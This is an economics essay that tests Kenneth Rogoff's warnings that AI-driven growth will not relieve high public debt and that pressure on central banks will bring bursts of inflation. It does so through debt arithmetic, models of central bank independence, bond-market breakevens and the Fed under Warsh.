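Suppose debt is 120% of GDP, the primary deficit is 2.1% of GDP, and the real interest rate and growth are both 2%. The debt ratio then rises by 2.1 points a year. If AI raises growth to 3% and the real rate also rises to 3%, the ratio still rises by 2.1 points a year, so the faster growth brings no relief. If the real rate rises only to 2.5%, the ratio rises by 1.5 points a year, which is 0.6 points less (0.5% of 120%). Growth would have to exceed the real rate by 1.75 points to stop the ratio from rising.

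In his Seoul lecture on 12 November 2026, Rogoff argued that growth and interest rates would rise together. 정 (2026), in *로고프 "부채 늘려 부양, 더 깊은 침체 불러..AI거품 꺼지면 한국은 큰 고통"*, reports his warning that real rates rise with productivity in economic models. Rogoff said that interest costs would therefore grow as much as tax revenue in countries with debt well above 100% of GDP.

This is hard to reconcile with his own research. His seven-century study did not find productivity to be a convincing driver of real rates, and he said much the same to the economist Tyler Cowen in Cowen (2025), *Kenneth Rogoff on Monetary Moves, Fiscal Gambits, and Classical Chess*. If productivity has only a weak effect on real rates, faster growth would relieve the debt after all, unless AI investment pushed up rates for other reasons.

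Even a strong link between productivity growth and interest rates would not cancel all the benefit. The 39-point improvement that Dynan and colleagues calculate already assumes that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth. If rates did not rise at all, the improvement would be 51 points. Higher rates reduce the improvement by 12 points over 30 years, while 30 points depend on Congress letting spending lag behind GDP. Rogoff's political argument therefore matters more than his argument about interest rates.

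Higher interest rates also take time to raise the government's costs, because the Treasury pays the original fixed rate on a bond until it matures. Only new borrowing and refinanced debt carry the higher rate. If debt is 120% of GDP and a quarter of it matures in the first year, a one-point rise in rates costs 0.3% of GDP that year, compared with 1.2% a year once the government has refinanced all of it. Faster growth, by contrast, immediately lowers the ratio of the entire debt to GDP.

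The delay helps less if interest rates rise years before growth does, as they would if AI investment came long before the productivity gains. If the Treasury eventually paid early December's ten-year real yield of 2.93% on all its debt while the economy grew at CBO's rate of 1.8%, a debt of 120% of GDP would rise by about 1.4 percentage points of GDP a year, even with no primary deficit.

Countries that are slow to adopt AI could face higher interest rates without the growth, because capital moves freely between them and the United States. Silicon Continent calculates that a one-percentage-point rise in rates would eventually cost France about 1% of GDP a year and Italy 1.3%.

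### How much debt an ageing country can carry

Auclert and colleagues make the best case for expecting investors to absorb much more debt, in a paper they presented at Jackson Hole in 2025. They treat the real interest rate as the price that balances the supply of assets with the demand for them. Supply consists of government debt, business capital and the market value of future profits, while demand comes from households and foreign investors. Older households own more assets than younger ones, so demand grows as the population ages. They estimate that ageing will add 220% of GDP to US asset demand between 2024 and 2100. If the government supplies many of those assets, its debt could reach 250% of GDP in 2100 with real rates no higher than in 2024.

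The Star's Bloomberg report *US debt-to-GDP of 250% won't push up rates* put that result in its headline, but the result depends on a large change in taxes or spending. Ageing also raises the cost of Social Security and public health care from 11% of GDP to nearly 20%. Under current policy, the debt ratio would rise by about 500 percentage points by 2100, far more than investors would want to hold at today's rates. To stabilise it at 250%, the government would have to permanently raise taxes or cut spending by about 12% of GDP, equivalent to raising the average tax rate on labour by 16 percentage points. If it only cut benefits, it would have to cut them by roughly half.

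The 250% figure also depends on Treasury bonds keeping their advantage over other assets as the government issues more of them. In the main estimate, extra debt worth 1% of GDP raises interest rates by 0.57 basis points, whereas CBO assumes 2. With CBO's figure, debt could reach only 180% of GDP without higher rates, or 120% if older savers did not also shift towards safe assets. Rogoff believes that the advantage is already fading. In his column on Bessent's Treasury, reprinted as *Kenneth Rogoff warns that fiddling with bond maturities won't save the US*, he wrote that US debt no longer trades as a special safe asset compared with that of other advanced economies.

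Real rates have also risen since that estimate, which starts from a safe real rate of 1.2% in 2024. That was below the growth rate, so existing debt shrank relative to GDP. Inflation-indexed Treasury yields are now more than double that 1.2%. Ageing may still lower real rates over several decades, but that would be too late to help with the debt the Treasury must refinance in the next few years.

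Auclert and colleagues are inconsistent on AI. In their introduction, they call faster productivity growth a net benefit to the budget because it reduces the burden of existing debt and the relative cost of old-age benefits. Later, they simulate productivity growth of 3% and conclude that higher interest rates make debt more expensive to stabilise and can worsen the government's position. The paper does not settle whether Rogoff's argument in Seoul is right.

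### Why Rogoff expects inflation rather than default

If growth does not repair the budget, the government can raise taxes, cut spending, default, use financial repression or allow inflation. Rogoff considers default unlikely because the United States borrows in dollars, which it can create, whereas Greece could not create euros. He told Patel that Japan has relied on financial repression, and that its central bank holds government debt worth almost 100% of GDP. The United States would find this harder because its economy depends more on financial markets and because foreigners own much of its debt. Washington can make American insurers buy Treasury bonds, but it cannot make French insurers do so.

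Rogoff still expects some financial repression in every advanced country, as he told Cowen. According to Patel's account of Rogoff's book, financial repression after the Second World War and the inflation of the 1970s brought the US debt ratio down to twenty-something per cent, when it would otherwise have been seventy-something per cent.

Rogoff's forecast of "10–20% inflation over a period" is a total, not a yearly rate. He told Patel that the country had just been through such an episode, and annual inflation during that episode peaked at about 9% in 2022. He gave Cowen a higher estimate of 20 to 25 points above target, which is explicitly cumulative. Over five years, it would mean inflation of about 6% a year.

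He also said that the post-pandemic inflation removed debt worth about 10% of GDP. The figure is plausible as an upper estimate. If debt is 100% of GDP and prices end up 10% higher than lenders expected, the debt's real value falls by about 9% of GDP. The actual loss to lenders was probably smaller, because some of the debt was short-term and some was indexed to inflation. Large deficits have since kept debt at around 100% of GDP. Rogoff says that inflation only "lets off steam" if the government keeps overspending, and he expects lenders to be much less forgiving after a second bout of inflation.

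### What Bessent's bond buybacks change

Inflation erodes debt only when it is higher than lenders expected, and it erodes long-term debt the most. Suppose lenders expect inflation of 2%, but it jumps to 6% and stays there for five years. The final payment on a five-year bond then buys 17.5% less than the lender expected. Someone who holds a one-year Treasury bill loses only about 4%, because after the first year lenders demand an interest rate that allows for 6% inflation.

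According to Rogoff's column, Bessent's 2026 buybacks would replace long-term bonds with short-term debt. Bessent thinks long-term rates are too high and wants to borrow short-term until they fall. If they do, he will have avoided locking in today's rates for decades. Rogoff concedes that Bessent "might be right" but regards higher rates as a return to normal. He also says the buybacks have done little to stop long-term yields from rising.

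The buybacks would make surprise inflation less useful to the government. In the example, replacing five-year bonds worth 10% of GDP with one-year bills reduces the debt that inflation can wipe out by about 1.4% of GDP. The buybacks would also make the budget more sensitive to the Fed, since each increase in short-term rates would raise the government's interest costs sooner. The government could inflate away debt it has to refinance every year only if the Fed kept short-term rates below inflation for years.

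## Whether central banks can resist pressure to tolerate inflation

High public debt and an AI boom lead to lasting inflation only if the central bank allows it. Central bank independence, the freedom to set interest rates without instructions from politicians, is meant to prevent that. Rogoff wrote one of the first papers in favour of independence, but he now thinks investors rely on it too much. Critics reply that independence has survived many political attacks and that central bankers have learned from past inflation.

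### The conservative central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that a society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than the society itself does. A small model shows why. The policymaker chooses inflation, π, to minimise

loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

Here y is output relative to its normal level, k is the extra output the policymaker wants, and λ is the weight the policymaker puts on output. Output differs from normal only if inflation surprises people or a shock hits the economy:

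y = π − expected inflation + shock

Suppose k is 2, λ is 1 and there is no shock. If people expect no inflation, the policymaker does best by creating 1% inflation, which raises output by 1. But people can work this out. Once they expect 1%, the best choice is 1.5%, and once they expect 1.5%, it is 1.75%. Expectations settle at λk, which is 2%, because that is the only rate at which the policymaker does what people expect. Output is then back at its normal level, but the country still has 2% inflation, which economists call the inflation bias.

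A central banker with a λ of 0.25 keeps average inflation at 0.5%. The drawback is that a lower λ leaves output more exposed to a bad shock that hits after people have formed their expectations. The central banker offsets part of the shock with extra inflation, which leaves output at shock ÷ (1 + λ).

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Output after a shock of −2 | −1 | −1.6 | −2 |
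| Inflation after that shock | 3% | 0.9% | 0% |

Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. In this version, λ should be small but not zero.

The model assumes that politicians leave the banker alone after the appointment. Politicians have most reason to interfere after a severe shock, when a tough banker accepts a deeper slump than they would. Rogoff expects central bank independence to fail in that situation.

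### Globalisation and the temptation to inflate

The 1985 model does not explain why policymakers want extra output. *Changing Central Bank Pressures and Inflation* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, 2024), which Rogoff co-wrote, traces this desire to monopoly power. Firms with little competition charge high prices and hire too few people. A central bank can offset this by stimulating demand, because many firms cannot change their prices right away and have to hire more workers to meet the extra orders. Firms that can change their prices raise them because they expect wages to rise.

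In their framework, long-run inflation is determined by where two long-run curves cross, one for supply and one for demand. Along the supply curve, higher output goes with higher wages and therefore higher inflation. Along the demand curve, higher inflation goes with lower output. Firms change prices at different times, so inflation makes the prices of similar goods drift apart, and the economy produces less from the same amount of work.

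Globalisation exposed firms to foreign competition, which reduced their monopoly power and left central banks with less of it to offset. World trade grew from 25% of world GDP in 1970 to 59% in 2007. Privatisation and weaker unions also reduced monopoly power. This could explain why inflation also fell in countries that hardly reformed their central banks. In Uganda it averaged 17.8% in the 1990s and 6.4% in the 2000s, although measures of the central bank's independence stayed the same or got worse.

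Afrouzi and colleagues expect the pressure to grow again because trade has stopped expanding relative to GDP and governments have more debt to inflate away. Higher real interest rates also contribute. When rates were near zero in the 2010s, central banks had little room to cut them, whatever politicians wanted. Higher rates give central banks room to cut, so they can yield to political pressure. This connects Rogoff's forecast for real rates with his forecast for inflation. Afrouzi and colleagues think inflation would probably surge occasionally and stay near the target in between.

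Their numerical example is striking. A moderate retreat from trade raises monopoly power by just 0.04%, and long-run inflation rises from 2% to 3.4%. The formula behind it is:

change in inflation ≈ (f − π)(f + d − π) ÷ d × proportional change in monopoly power

They assume that firms change prices f = 1.2 times a year on average and that households discount the future by d = 4% a year. With inflation starting at 2%, the multiplier is 36. Silvana Tenreyro, a former Bank of England policymaker who commented on the paper, considers a discount rate of 2% reasonable. That would raise the multiplier to 71 and the increase in inflation to 2.8 points, so the example is a poor guide to how much inflation would rise. Jonathan Pingle, another participant in the discussion, cited estimates that globalisation lowered inflation by only about 0.2 points a year for a decade.

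Tenreyro and Donald Kohn, a former vice chairman of the Fed, also doubted that central banks behave this way. Kohn said that monopoly power is a matter for competition authorities, and Tenreyro said that central banks aim for the output they think is consistent with their inflation target. In the 1985 model, that means k is zero, so there is no inflation bias whatever the value of λ. Tenreyro noted that, when she wrote, British consumption was still 2% below its pre-pandemic level, yet the Bank of England was concentrating on inflation. Both noted that globalisation peaked in 2008 and that very low inflation followed. Near-zero interest rates may explain part of that, but the decade after 2008 gives little support to the idea that less trade means more inflation.

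These objections are convincing for central banks that politicians leave alone. Rogoff replied in the discussion that central bank independence is recent and nobody can guarantee it will last. If he is right, the relevant k is the one politicians can impose.

*Monetary Policy without Commitment* (Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, 2025), published in the *American Economic Review* in July 2026, presents the full version of the model. It also shows how inflation moves over time and how much it harms households. In one simulation, a very small increase in taxes and other labour market distortions raises long-run inflation from 2% to 6%. Inflation first jumps to 6.6%, then takes seven months to fall to within a quarter of a percentage point of 6%. Households lose the equivalent of about 0.5% of their consumption, but would lose almost nothing if the central bank could commit to 2%.

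The initial jump occurs because stimulus is most tempting early on, before prices have diverged. But an overshoot of 0.6 points is small compared with the episode that left US prices 10% or more above target. The simulation fits a lasting move to higher inflation better than the bursts Rogoff predicts. Those would require large new shocks, or politicians who take control of monetary policy temporarily.

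### What AI would do to the pressure

Afrouzi and colleagues briefly mention the possibility that AI could act as a second globalisation, expanding supply and making central banks' job easier. In their framework, AI would have to reduce monopoly power or relieve public finances through growth, strongly enough to outweigh the forces pushing the other way. Higher productivity alone would not make central banks' job easier, because it does not appear in the formula for long-run inflation.

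The framework has further implications that they do not draw. If cheap AI lets small firms compete with large ones, it should lower inflation as imports did. If a few companies control the best systems and charge high prices for them, it should raise inflation. AI that weakens workers' bargaining power would lower inflation, as the decline of unions did. The effect of AI on inflation therefore depends on who gains market power, which is hard to predict.

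Job losses could create political pressure to tolerate inflation even while AI makes goods cheaper. Rogoff told Patel that very rapid automation would make today's populism "seem like nothing". If politicians respond to job losses by demanding twice as much extra output, so that k rises from 2 to 4, the inflation bias in the 1985 model rises only from 0.5% to 1% when λ is 0.25. If they also replace the banker with one whose λ is 1, it rises to 4%, so the change of banker would matter more than the job losses.

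### How politicians could override the Fed

Rogoff told Patel that Congress and the president have many ways to override the Fed, especially if they declare a wartime or pandemic-style emergency. He thought they could temporarily take back some of the Fed's independence more easily than people assume, and he named a shock from AI as one possible occasion. He said some technology executives already want to let Bessent run monetary policy.

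The Fed's legal protection from political pressure is limited, because Congress created it by ordinary legislation and can change its powers the same way. The Fed has also yielded to such pressure before. From 1942 to 1951 it held down long-term Treasury yields to make the war and its debts cheaper to finance, and consumer prices rose by more than 10% in 1947. Without an emergency, a president would find it harder to make the Fed tolerate inflation, because twelve people vote on interest rates and the seven governors among them serve terms of up to 14 years.

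Investors can also raise borrowing costs when politicians interfere with a central bank. In the Harvard Magazine interview, Rogoff described independence as a way for politicians to commit themselves not to cut rates for short-term gain, and warned that premature cuts push long-term rates up. If a cut lowers the real short-term rate by one point for two years, the rate's ten-year average falls by only 0.2 points. If the cut also raises the average inflation investors expect over the decade by half a point, the ten-year yield rises by 0.3 points, and mortgages become more expensive.

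This argument partly undermines Rogoff's inflation forecast. A president who wants cheaper mortgages gains little from a rate cut that makes them more expensive. Tenreyro likewise expected sharp market reactions to deter a heavily indebted government from interfering with the central bank. Politicians could get around this deterrent by combining rate cuts with financial repression, which would be easier to justify in an emergency.

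Patel also objected that politicians may like having an independent Fed because they can blame it. Rogoff agreed and said this is one reason President Trump attacks it. But he thought being able to blame the Fed would no longer be enough for politicians once higher rates on mortgages, student loans and car loans caused real pain. He did not say how much pain that would take.

### Independence on paper and in practice

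Legal reforms worldwide have mostly made central banks more independent. IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt, cites a count by Davide Romelli in which reforms after 2016 increased legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in only 7. Populist governments are an exception. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan describe how such governments weaken the legal protection of central banks without dismissing their governors. The fact that a governor remains in office is therefore weak evidence that the bank's independence is secure.

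The law is also a poor guide to what central bankers do under pressure. In *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) review the research and report that political pressure often leads central banks to change their policies, and that this pressure doesn't come only from populists. Rogoff likewise wrote in 2019 that the letter of the law has "little meaning if political support is lacking" (quoted in Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*).

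Rogoff (2024) went further in an opinion piece, suggesting that tolerating more inflation may help central banks keep their independence. A central bank that lets inflation run at 3% may avoid a confrontation in which it would lose its powers. His forecast could therefore hold whether the Fed keeps or loses its independence, which makes his view harder to disprove. Inflation is a better test than independence. If an independent central bank repeatedly brought inflation back to 2%, that would be evidence against him.

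### How far investors trust the Fed

In early December 2026, ordinary Treasury bonds yielded 2.14 percentage points more than inflation-indexed ones at ten years and 2.11 points more at thirty years. These narrow gaps suggest that investors trust the Fed to bring inflation down and keep it down.

Rogoff's forecast implies a much wider gap. He told Patel that the kind of crisis he describes is more likely than not within a decade. He guesses that it would bring at least 20 points of inflation above target, or about 2 points a year over ten years. If investors expected 2% inflation otherwise and gave such a burst a 50% chance, the gap would be about 3 points. Under the same assumptions, a gap of 2.14 points corresponds to a chance of about 7%.

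The calculation is rough because the gap between ordinary and indexed bond yields reflects more than expected inflation. Indexed bonds are harder to trade, which raises their yields and narrows the gap, while the compensation investors want for uncertain inflation widens it. For investors to share Rogoff's view, these effects would have to hide almost a full percentage point of expected inflation, which seems unlikely.

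Investors can underestimate inflation, as they did recently. In October 2021 the gap in yield between ordinary and inflation-protected five-year bonds implied inflation of about 2.5% to 3% a year, but consumer prices rose by about 4% a year over the next five years. Much of that rise came from shocks that nobody could have priced in, including two wars. But Rogoff's argument is also about shocks, and bond prices that imply modest inflation are poor evidence of how the Fed would behave in an emergency that investors do not expect.

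### Warsh's first months as chair

Warsh took the job arguing that AI would bring inflation down and so allow lower interest rates, which the president also wanted. But after Warsh spoke at Jackson Hole on 28 August 2026, Rogoff said that Warsh had opened the door to an increase in September. The Fed did raise its rate that month, weeks before the midterm elections, and has not cut it since.

This is real evidence against the simplest version of Rogoff's worry, in which a president appoints a compliant chair and gets rate cuts. It is weaker evidence that the Fed will insist on 2%, because even a policymaker content with 3% inflation would raise rates when inflation reached 3.8%. Also, a committee sets rates, and Warsh has one vote on it. A new chair whom investors suspect of favouring low rates also has a reason to look tough at first.

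His review of the Fed's methods could matter more than any single rate decision. On 17 June he announced five task forces, including one that will examine the causes of inflation and "weigh the full range of ideas for delivering price stability". Money and Banking's *Rethinking the Fed's Inflation Framework* calls the project the broadest reconsideration of US monetary policy since the Fed adopted its 2% target in 2012, and says it is overdue because five years of above-target inflation threaten the Fed's credibility. Kohn had hoped in 2024 that the Fed's next review would strengthen its commitment to stable prices. Tenreyro had listed a change in a central bank's mandate as one way political pressure could succeed. A higher or vaguer target would let the Fed tolerate more inflation without any politician overruling it.

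It is too early to know how an AI scenario analysis announced on 16 November will affect policy. If Warsh later cuts rates because he expects AI to lower inflation, outsiders will struggle to tell whether he is acting on a sound forecast or conceding to the president. Greenspan had to make the same kind of judgement in the 1990s, but inflation was already low then, so a mistake would have done less harm. A recession that begins while inflation is still above 3% would be a better test of whether the Fed can resist pressure to tolerate inflation, because the Fed would have to choose between supporting employment and reducing inflation further.
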